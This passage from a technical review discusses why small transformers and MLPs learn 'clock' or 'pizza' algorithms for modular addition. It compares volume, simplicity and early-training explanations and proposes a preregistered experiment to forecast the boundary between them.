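The sum of squared weights at a given loss is a reasonable candidate for measuring simplicity because weight decay penalizes it, a reason that doesn't depend on which algorithm networks learn. Researchers could build a clock and a pizza by hand in the same transformer, reduce the weights of each as far as possible while keeping the loss at or below a set level, and compare the sums. They could repeat this at several attention rates and publish the predicted winners before training any networks from random weights. Publishing first would prevent them from switching to a measure that fits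 the results, though the one they chose could still be wrong.

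## The view that early training decides

Volume and simplicity are properties of finished solutions, but training starts from random weights that contain weak traces of many partial solutions, and it strengthens some faster than others. On the early-training view, the partial solutions that grow fastest determine the algorithm. If the parts of the pizza algorithm grow first and bring the loss down, there may be little pressure left to learn the clock algorithm, even if a clock solution would have occupied more volume or needed smaller weights.

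A weak version of this view is true of Zhong and colleagues' networks. These networks were trained without batch noise, so for a given architecture and training set, the starting weights determine which algorithm a network learns. The view is only useful if some simple property of those weights, or of the first few training steps, predicts the algorithm.

### A pizza pattern early in a clock's training

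Zhong and colleagues applied circle isolation to one network with ordinary attention at several points in its training and plotted the correct logits. Early on, these logits depended on a − b, as they do in a pizza network. This dependence gradually disappeared as the network became a clock.

This order makes sense if the attention weights start out nearly equal. When the matrices that compute them are small, each of the two tokens gets a weight of about 0.5, so the network begins by averaging its inputs. The pizza algorithm needs only this average, but the clock algorithm can't form until training has made the weights vary with the tokens. Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

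In this network the pizza pattern appeared first, but the clock still replaced it. This supports the idea that one algorithm can be quicker to reach than the other, but it counts against the simplest early-training view, that the algorithm that appears first wins. Either something later in training decided the outcome, or the start already favoured the clock in a way the logits didn't yet show.

It is also only one run. Zhong and colleagues judged the pattern by eye, and they note that the embedding directions they isolated may not have formed circles at every stage. They don't report how often the pattern appears in other clocks, or whether networks that end as pizzas look different at the same stage. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) warns that claims about grokking based on a single seed can mislead. In its small networks, individual random seeds flipped between generalising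 and failing to generalise.

### Which frequencies survive

There is much better evidence on the related question of how a network ends up with its particular circles. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated the frequencies as species competing for limited resources. They trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on the concatenated embeddings of a and b. A randomly initialized embedding table contains a little of every frequency, but usually only three to five circles survived training.

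They measured how much of frequency k an embedding table contains by its signal, ‖F_k‖², where

F_k = Σₙ e^(−2πikn/p) · Eₙ

Here Eₙ is the embedding of the number n. The signal is large when the embeddings already lie roughly on a circle of frequency k.

To see whether a frequency's starting signal predicts its survival, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from the same starting embedding table, each with a different random MLP and training set. They did this for ten tables. A frequency's starting signal correlated strongly (0.85) with the share of runs in which it survived. But the same table led to different circles in different runs, so the starting embedding alone doesn't decide the outcome.

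Ding and colleagues also changed the signals directly, which gives better evidence of cause. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. In another test, they gave two frequencies substantial signals and set the others close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived a frequency that had started with almost no signal, which they could not explain.

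The second predictor was how fast a signal changed in the first four training steps. Weight decay made all the signals shrink at first, and the frequencies whose signals shrank least were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the starting signal and this early change separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy.

The classifier's accuracy adds little to the other results unless Ding and colleagues tested it on roughly equal numbers of surviving and non-surviving frequencies. With p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, and if three to five survive, predicting that none will is correct for 83% to 90% of them.

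The number of surviving circles rose as the embedding dimension increased from 16 to 128. In the paper's analogy, a larger embedding provides more resources. Raising weight decay from zero reduced the number of circles. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise.

The circles also affect one another. Ding and colleagues modeled the signals with a linear differential equation in which each signal's growth rate is a weighted sum of all the signals plus a constant. Some pairs of circles helped each other grow, and others held each other back. The equation fit the signals closely, but with 29 frequencies it has 870 coefficients, which the researchers estimated from the same training runs it describes. Setting most of the coefficients to zero gave comparable results, which makes overfitting less of a concern, but the researchers still didn't use the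 equation to forecast a run from its start.

### Grids and circles

The random start can also affect which structure a network forms. *Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) studied very small networks that add two-dimensional embeddings and pass the sum through 32 ReLU neurons. For addition modulo 17, some of these networks arranged the inputs in a circle and others in a grid. In a perfect grid, all pairs with the same answer have sums at the same few points, so the network can read the answer from the position of the sum. In a circle, the sums for each answer lie along a line through the centre, as in the pizza algorithm.

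Muşat explains the two structures with two forces on the sums E_a + E_b. The first is clustering, in which sums with the same answer attract each other and sums with different answers repel each other. The repulsion is stronger when the sums are close, because the network has to fit a boundary between them.

The second force, alignment, depends on weight decay. Weight decay keeps the neurons' constants small, so each neuron switches on at a line close to the centre, and only the direction of its weights can vary. The weights then turn towards the sums the neurons should respond to. This pulls sums with the same answer outwards along a shared direction and pushes away sums with different answers on the same side of the centre.

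To test this explanation, Muşat simulated particles that moved only under these forces. The particles formed the same structures as the embeddings. Out of 100 simulations, the number that ended in circles rose from 0 to 17 to 56 as the strength of alignment rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2. In the real networks, the number of circles out of 100 rose from 0 to 18 across the four levels of weight decay. The match is encouraging, although Muşat based the force formulas on intuition and did not derive them from the gradients.

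At the setting where 18 networks formed circles, the other 82 had the same architecture and weight decay but did not. The random start can therefore help determine which procedure a network learns, as well as which frequency. However, Muşat did not identify a property of the start that predicts which networks form circles. Both groups also performed poorly at that setting, with average validation accuracies of 60% for the networks with circles and 47% for the rest. A two-dimensional embedding can hold only one circle, so no other circle can compensate for the input pairs on which the pizza algorithm is weak.

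### How one frequency takes over a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives the most detailed account of the race. Its networks have one hidden layer and add their inputs, and the theory assumes that neurons square their input and that weights start very small. Each neuron has one input weight for every number and one output weight for every candidate answer. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, so a neuron with random weights starts as a mixture of all the frequencies.

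At each frequency, the neuron's input wave has strength α and phase φ, and its output wave has strength β and phase ψ. (This α is unrelated to the attention rate.) In a trained neuron the output phase is twice the input phase, so the important quantity is the misalignment, D = 2φ − ψ.

While the weights are tiny, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. The gradient for one neuron then hardly depends on the other neurons, and the frequencies within a neuron don't affect each other either. Each frequency follows its own three equations:

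dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

dD/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D

The third equation as published has a minus sign inside the bracket, but the paper's separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus sign.

The third equation aligns the phases by turning D towards zero from either side, faster as the waves get stronger. The first two equations control the strength of the waves. Both waves grow when D is under 90°, because cos D is then positive, and shrink when D is over 90°, until D falls below 90°. Growth accelerates because the percentage growth rate of α is proportional to β, so a small early lead becomes a very large one.

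We can see this by solving the equations for three frequencies in the same neuron that start with equal strengths but different misalignments:

| Starting misalignment | Growth of β when the leader has grown 10-fold | Growth of β when the leader has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 times | 100 times |
| 60° | 4.9 times | 8.8 times |
| 120° | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

The paper proves that if all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably ends up dominating the neuron. It calls this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the idea that a few parts of a random network happen to start with weights that suit the task. Zhong and colleagues had used the same term in 2023, when they conjectured that Model A's three main circles began as winning tickets.

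In an ordinary random initialization, the frequencies also differ in strength, which can matter more than phase. By the equations above, a frequency that starts 60° out of alignment but 10% stronger in both layers stays ahead of a perfectly aligned one. We therefore need both strength and phase to predict which frequency wins. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that a strong initial signal helps a circle survive, though they measured signals in the embedding table, not in single neurons.

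The same pattern appeared in the paper's experiments with ReLU neurons and p = 23, except that small amounts of other frequencies remained. When the researchers held back a quarter of the pairs and used a weight decay of 2, each neuron's main frequency was already emerging by step 2,200, when the network had memorised its training pairs. Weight decay later removed most of the other frequencies, and accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. The competition between frequencies in this set-up is therefore well under way before the network generalises.

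*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) analyses a similar race in networks where each hidden unit multiplies three numbers, one depending on a, one on b and one on the candidate answer. When the random initial weights are vanishingly small, these networks learn the frequencies greedily, and different frequencies become active at different times. The result covers training on all p² pairs, so it doesn't address generalisation.

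We don't always learn much about the whole network by predicting each neuron's frequency. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, every frequency becomes dominant in at least one neuron. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also found that the surviving frequencies were spread almost evenly over the neurons. Ding and colleagues' networks kept only a few circles, perhaps because all their neurons read from one shared embedding table and can use only the frequencies that survive there.

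### Late and steady learning

The size of the starting weights can affect when a network generalises. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, multiplied the starting weights of a one-layer ReLU network by a scale factor and trained it on 70% of the pairs modulo 113. With small factors, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose steadily along with training accuracy. Above a factor of about 0.4, the network grokked, which they defined as taking longer to go from memorising to generalising than it took to memorise.

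They then checked whether the two routes led to different features by scoring how concentrated each neuron's weights were on a few waves. A neuron that splits its weight equally between the sine and cosine of one frequency scores 0.5, and a random neuron would score below 0.03. The average was 0.43 for the networks that grokked and 0.53 for those that learned steadily, so both kinds relied on neurons with one main frequency.

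The networks differed in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Among the steady learners, networks with smaller starting weights could lose more of their weights without losing accuracy, but they ended with a higher training loss. The networks that grokked showed no such trade-off. The trade-off also disappeared among the steady learners when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 to 200, so it isn't a general property of steady learning. The researchers found no relationship between how well a network compressed and its local learning coefficient, λ, so these two measures of simplicity shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

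Stronger weight decay made it possible to remove 95% of the weights of some steady learners with a 5% drop in accuracy. But in those networks the concentration score fell by nearly a factor of ten, so the neurons no longer relied on single frequencies. The claim that both routes lead to the same features doesn't hold in this extreme case.

The similar scores provide little evidence about whether the networks learned clock or pizza. A neuron in either algorithm can work at a single frequency, and the score doesn't measure how the neuron's two input phases relate to each other. Two networks could therefore have the same score and still combine a and b differently.

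### From frequencies to algorithms

None of this work predicts whether a network will learn a clock or a pizza. Most of the studies chose an architecture that settles much of the question in advance, and the others didn't test for it:

| Study | How the network combines a and b | Clock or pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Concatenates their embeddings | Not tested |
| Muşat | Adds their embeddings | Circles always give a pizza |
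| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Adds their input weights | Each neuron has a pizza-like distance factor |
| *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* | Multiplies a term in a by a term in b | The products are those of a clock |
| Manning-Coe and colleagues | Uses separate weights for a and b | Not tested |

Frequencies compete in both the third and fourth networks, although one adds its inputs and the other multiplies them. Knowing which frequency will win therefore isn't enough to predict which algorithm will use it. To predict the algorithm, we would need some other quantity that differs early in training between networks that will learn the clock and networks that will learn the pizza, when the architecture is the same.

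Even the frequencies a network uses may change after it first generalises. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) followed transformers trained on addition modulo 53. The part of the network that carries the computation formed at grokking, but it gained more rotational components as training continued with weight decay. An early forecast that is correct when a network first generalises could therefore become wrong later.

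The learning rule, the method used to update the weights, could also matter. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) argues that it can select which solution a network reaches. On addition modulo 31, though, the networks trained under both of the paper's rules relied on a small set of frequencies. In every seed, keeping the strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones. Changing the learning rule therefore needn't change the general method, and this test doesn't distinguish clocks from pizzas.

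Ding and colleagues' result on embedding dimension suggests one possible link. If wider transformers also keep more circles, they can cover the pizza's weak pairs more easily, which might partly explain why wide networks learn pizzas at higher attention rates. Nobody appears to have tested this.

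## Can any account forecast where the pizza gives way to the clock?

A useful forecast would give, before training, the attention rate at which networks of a given width switch from pizza to clock. The papers behind the volume, simplicity and early-training views don't give this number. We can still check how well each view fits what Zhong and colleagues observed, and work out what a useful forecast would need.

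### Scoring the three views

In the table, "predicts" means that you can derive the result from the view without knowing the outcome. "Can fit" means that you can derive it only by adding an assumption after seeing the outcome. "Silent" means that the view gives no reason to expect the result or its opposite.

| Observation | Volume | Simplicity | Early training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza at α = 0 | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
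| Clock at α = 1 | Can fit | Can fit | Can fit |
| Boundary rises with width | Can fit | Silent | Can fit |
| Mixed outcomes near the boundary | Predicts | Can fit | Predicts |
| An occasional wide pizza at α = 1 | Can fit | Silent | Can fit |
| Most runs non-circular | Can fit | Silent | Can fit |

The volume view has no "silent" entries only because nobody has measured the volumes. Its supporters can therefore assume that clocks have more volume at α = 1, and that pizzas gain volume faster than clocks as networks widen. The view's one distinctive prediction is that both algorithms should appear wherever their volumes are close, because it gives each algorithm a probability instead of picking one.

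The simplicity account predicts a single algorithm for each setting. It can explain mixed outcomes only if the two algorithms are almost equally simple, so that the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. The account can fit the clock at α = 1 if we measure simplicity by the weights needed for a given margin. It can't predict the effect of width until someone calculates those weights for networks of different widths. Its measures also compare only two algorithms, both of which use circles.

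The early-training account predicts mixed outcomes because each network starts from different weights. It fits less well at α = 1, where the one run that Zhong and colleagues followed showed an early pizza pattern but became a clock. Results from other set-ups could help the account explain the effect of width and the existence of non-circular networks. Ding and colleagues found that larger embeddings keep more circles, and Muşat found that some random starts lead to grids, but neither studied these transformers.

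The best forecast so far came from extrapolating past results, not from any of the three views. Zhong and colleagues extended their own diagram to a width of 1,024 and found a network with ordinary attention that had learned the pizza algorithm, though it took several tries. Any account therefore has to predict better than a line fitted to past runs with no theory behind it.

### Why constant attention is an easy case

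All three views predict the first row correctly, but we can predict it without them. The clock has to multiply the two tokens' vectors, which a network with constant attention can't do. So if the choice is between clock and pizza, expressive power alone (the range of computations that some setting of the weights can carry out) leaves only the pizza.

Constant attention allows one other solution. The ReLU layer receives x₂ + A(x₁ + x₂), where A combines the heads' learned matrices. If A moves the circle into a different pair of dimensions, the layer gets the position of b in one pair and the sum of both positions in the other. It can recover the position of a by subtraction, so its neurons can have separate phases for the two inputs, as in a concatenating MLP. Trained networks mostly keep the phases nearly equal, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests that separate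 phases are harder to learn in this architecture. The case α = 0 therefore gives a little evidence about what training favours, but none about why a network would average its inputs when it could multiply them in attention.

A network can implement either algorithm at any attention rate above zero. For the clock, it can make up for weaker attention with larger weights elsewhere. For the pizza, it only needs to set the matrices that compute the attention weights to zero, so that each token gets the same weight. If expressive power alone determined which algorithm a network learns, the boundary would therefore be just above α = 0 at every width.

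Zhong and colleagues instead found the boundary at intermediate attention rates, and it rose with width. A strong test of an account would be to use it to predict, in advance, the attention rate at which networks of width 128 switch from the pizza to the clock, and how much that rate rises each time the width doubles. Correctly predicting the algorithm at α = 1 is weaker evidence, since a random guess between the two would be right half the time.

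### How precise a volume forecast must be

Suppose that clocks and pizzas fit the training data equally well, and that the pizza's local learning coefficient, λ, is lower by 0.2. With 2,785 training pairs, their free energies differ by 0.2 × ln 2,785, or 1.59 nats. The odds in favor of the pizza are then e^1.59, about 4.9 to 1, so 83% of networks should learn it, compared with 50% if λ were equal. Both figures assume that training reaches regions of parameter space in proportion to their Bayesian probability, and that only λ affects the relative volumes of the clock and pizza regions.

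A difference of 0.2 is tiny. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for networks of squaring neurons in which each neuron adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, which is 88 for p = 59. If the same held here and one algorithm needed just one more neuron than the other, the difference would be about 700 nats, and the algorithm with more neurons would almost never appear. The two algorithms' values of λ would therefore have to match almost exactly for both to appear in the same setting, unless training doesn't follow volume.

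Resolving a difference of 0.2 in λ requires an accuracy of 0.2% if λ is 100, and 0.02% if it is 1,000. The estimates are far less precise. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) reports estimates from the hackathon project that differed by about 10% between runs and by up to a factor of two from theory. Lakkapragada's coefficients were 13% to 14% too low.

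Tests of the estimator itself look better, but they don't establish this kind of accuracy. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that in small ReLU networks, the usual estimate agreed almost exactly with a slower method that computes the full gradient at every step. This shows that the faster sampling works, but it doesn't show that either method gives the true λ. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares sampling methods on deep linear networks, where λ is known from theory, and finds that methods that adapt the step size for each weight do best. It measures errors relative to λ, and even a 1% error would be 10 units if λ were 1,000.

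The noise level during sampling is also a choice. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives a general form of the estimator in which an inverse temperature β replaces the standard 1/log n, and a lower β means more noise. The theory allows any fixed multiple of the standard value. Cullen and colleagues used β = 30/n, which is about a fifth of the standard value for their roughly 1,124 training pairs. More noise moves the sampler to higher losses, where λ can differ, so they treated absolute values as meaningful only up to an unknown scale.

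An unknown scale factor in the estimates would distort a forecast of the boundary less than a forecast of the odds. If every estimate is twice its true value, a difference of 0.2 looks like 0.4, and the forecast probability rises from 83% to 96%. But a difference of zero is still zero, so the predicted boundary doesn't move. This holds only if the scale factor is the same for clocks and pizzas, which nobody has shown.

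Random errors are harder to tolerate. Suppose λ is 100 and estimates of it for networks of one kind have a standard deviation of 5. Researchers would need about 5,000 clocks and 5,000 pizzas to estimate the difference in λ between them with a standard error of 0.1. The resulting forecast of 83% would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Training 11 new networks and counting the pizzas would give the same precision.

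Estimating λ from trained networks is therefore a poor way to predict the outcome where researchers can already train them. An exact formula for each algorithm would be much more useful, because it would remove the sampling error and might extend to untried settings. Cullen and colleagues give formulas only for squaring neurons and leave ReLU networks and transformers to future work.

The zone of mixed outcomes gives another check on the volume view. The pizza's share falls from 90% to 10% when the log odds change by 4.4 nats, which corresponds to a change of 0.55 in the difference in λ. If this zone covered a tenth of the attention-rate scale and the difference in λ changed steadily, that difference would change by only 5.5 between α = 0 and α = 1. An error of 1 in estimating it would then misplace the boundary by 0.18 in α.

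### An experiment with forecasts fixed in advance

The published studies already contain many parts of a decisive experiment. Zhong and colleagues covered a wide range of attention rates and widths but made no forecasts for those runs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* covers hundreds of seeds, but only at α = 0 and α = 1. Panickssery and Vaintrob's λ estimates don't separate clocks from pizzas.

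A combined experiment could use these settings:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Task and depth | Addition modulo 59, one layer |
| Attention rates | 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1 |
| Widths | 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 |
| Random seeds | 100 for each combination |
| Attention weights | αM + (1 − α)J/2, so that every row adds up to 1 |
| Optimiser, learning rate and weight decay | The same for every run |

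This makes 4,500 runs. If a third of them have circular embeddings, as they did in 2023, each combination has about 33 circular networks. A pizza share of 50% among those would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to locate a boundary. The computing time is manageable, since Zhong and colleagues used 226 days on a single V100 graphics processor for their whole project and expected a replication to need much less.

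The researchers should classify every run as one of five outcomes: a pizza, a clock, a circular network that fits neither description, a non-circular network, or a network that fails to reach 100% accuracy. They should publish the classification rules, including all cut-offs, before training. Otherwise a forecast could look accurate because someone chose which networks to leave out.

Each view would have to provide its forecasts in a different form:

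- The volume view would give a probability for each outcome in each combination. It could estimate volumes from hand-built solutions or a separate set of networks, but it could not use counts of how often training reached them.
- The simplicity view would name the algorithm that needs the smallest sum of squared weights to reach a set loss, and say how confident it is.
- The early-training view would provide a rule that uses the first 100 epochs of a run to forecast that run's outcome. In one constant-attention network, accuracy was already 99.7% after 600 epochs, so a rule that waited that long would mostly describe a finished network.

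The simple alternative is a logistic fit, in which the log odds of a clock are b₀ + b₁α + b₂·log(width). The researchers would estimate the three coefficients from the runs at widths up to 256, then forecast the outcomes at 512 and 1,024. A version with more coefficients could cover all five outcomes. If the difference in free energy were linear in α and log(width), the volume view would imply this same formula, so it must supply the coefficients without using the outcomes.

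A logarithmic score can compare the forecasts. It takes the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome and computes minus its natural logarithm, so lower scores are better. Suppose that 83% of the circular networks in one combination are pizzas:

| Forecast for a pizza | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 83% | 0.46 |
| 96% | 0.58 |

A twofold error in the scale of λ would produce the overconfident forecast of 96%, which loses about half the advantage over guessing.

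An account that only matched the logistic fit would still be an achievement, because it would do so without using the outcomes the fit is based on. To show that it explains more than the diagram does, it should also forecast what happens when researchers add attention heads or widen only the ReLU layer. Neither change affects α or the width, so the logistic fit would give the same forecast.

A rule based on early training needs a stricter comparison, because it uses data from part of each run. Among networks with the same α and width, the rule would have to predict which seeds become clocks more accurately than a forecast that gives every seed the average odds for that group.

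Two further changes would test the volume view specifically. Small random batches add noise that can move training between regions, so the outcomes should be closer to the volume forecasts than with full batches. Halving the training set should make little difference, because it lowers the logarithm of n only from 7.9 to 7.2. If the losses stay equal and the difference in λ stays at 0.2, the forecast falls from 83% to 81%. A large shift in the boundary would mean something besides this difference in λ had changed.

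### Starting from a trained clock

Fresh networks can't show whether the outcome depends on the path that training took. To test this, researchers could train a clock at α = 1, then repeatedly lower α by 0.05 and continue training until α reaches zero. At each step, they would classify the network and compare it with fresh networks at the same attention rate. The clock has to fail by α = 0, so the interesting range is between zero and the boundary for fresh networks.

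If the network switches from the clock to the pizza near that boundary, the properties of the finished solutions probably matter more than the starting point. If it keeps the clock well below the boundary, where networks trained from scratch learn the pizza, the training path matters.

The reverse test starts from a pizza at α = 0 and raises the attention rate. At α = 0, the matrices that compute the attention weights have no effect on the output, so only weight decay acts on them. At the settings that Zhong and colleagues used, 20,000 steps would shrink these matrices by a factor of about 10^17, which would make the attention weights equal. If each row of weights adds up to 1, mixing them with the equal weights used at α = 0 changes nothing, so the network would compute exactly the same logits at every α.

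But a network with zeros in these matrices is also stuck, because each matrix gets a gradient only if the other is non-zero. The researchers would have to add small random numbers to both before raising α, then see whether these numbers grow into a clock or decay during training.

If, for example, the clock survives down to α = 0.2 and the pizza survives up to α = 0.7, the outcome between those rates depends on whether α is rising or falling, which physicists call hysteresis. A wider gap would mean that the path matters more, while two switches at the same rate would count against the early-training view.

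The gap could depend on width. Zhong and colleagues found a wide network that uses the pizza algorithm, which suggests that networks can still learn it at α = 1 if they are wide enough.

The test needs two controls. Some networks should continue training at their original attention rate for just as long, to show whether they would change algorithm anyway. The researchers should also repeat the test with small batches, because if a network keeps using the clock algorithm when there is no batch noise, that doesn't refute the claim that pizzas have more volume.

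### If clock and pizza are points on one continuum

If the 2025 critics are right, the networks differ in degree, and a forecast of "clock" or "pizza" depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The experiment can still use the same grid and seeds, but the forecast should be of a continuous quantity.

Phase alignment is a natural choice. *On the geometry and topology of representations* measures it with a torus distance, which is the number of steps around the circle between the value of a and the value of b that each neuron responds to most. Modulo 59, the distance is 0 if the two phases are equal and averages about 15 if they are independent.

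Researchers would have to decide in advance how to locate each neuron's response. The maximum mean discrepancies between the paper's distributions of torus distance depend on whether the calculation uses the peak or the average response position:

| Comparison | Using the peak | Using the average position |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| Adding MLP and constant attention | 0.303 | 0.773 |
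| Adding MLP and ordinary attention | 0.389 | 0.752 |
| Concatenating MLP and constant attention | 0.632 | 0.702 |
| Concatenating MLP and ordinary attention | 0.570 | 0.639 |

The two kinds of transformer are close to each other whether measured by the peak or by the average position. But they are closer to the adding MLP by the peak and closer to the concatenating MLP by the average position. This may be because the adding MLPs have a torus distance of exactly zero, so even a slight spread separates the distributions. The average torus distance in steps would be a safer target, since a slight spread hardly changes it.

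Torus distance can't detect a wave in a + b, so the researchers should also forecast how much of the variation in the neurons' inputs comes from such a wave. They should record both quantities for each frequency and for the whole network, in case some networks are hybrids.

Each forecast would be a number, such as an average distance of 3 steps at α = 0.5 and width 256. Squared error could replace the logarithmic score, and a linear fit on α and the logarithm of width could replace the logistic fit.

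The same data would also test whether networks lie on a continuum between clock and pizza. At an attention rate near the 2023 boundary, the 100 seeds might form two clusters, one with small values and one with large values. If the share of networks in each cluster changed as α rose, that would justify the categories "clock" and "pizza". If the seeds instead formed a single cluster that shifted gradually, the boundary would be a product of the cut-offs.

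The three views would also have to change. If solutions with different phase gaps form one connected region of equal loss, a single λ could describe the whole region and would not favour any particular gap. The volume view would then have to specify how volume is spread along the region. The simplicity view would have to predict that the network learns the gap that needs the smallest weights, and the early-training view would require the gap after 100 epochs to predict the final one. The path test would check whether the gap follows the same curve when α falls as when it rises.

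Variation between random seeds will probably limit any forecast based only on α and width. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, networks with ordinary attention and identical settings ranged widely on the 2023 metrics. The paper attributes this to how well a network's frequencies work together and how far its neurons move away from equal phases. A forecast that gives every seed the same value can at best predict the average, so measurements from early training would help most in predicting the differences between seeds.
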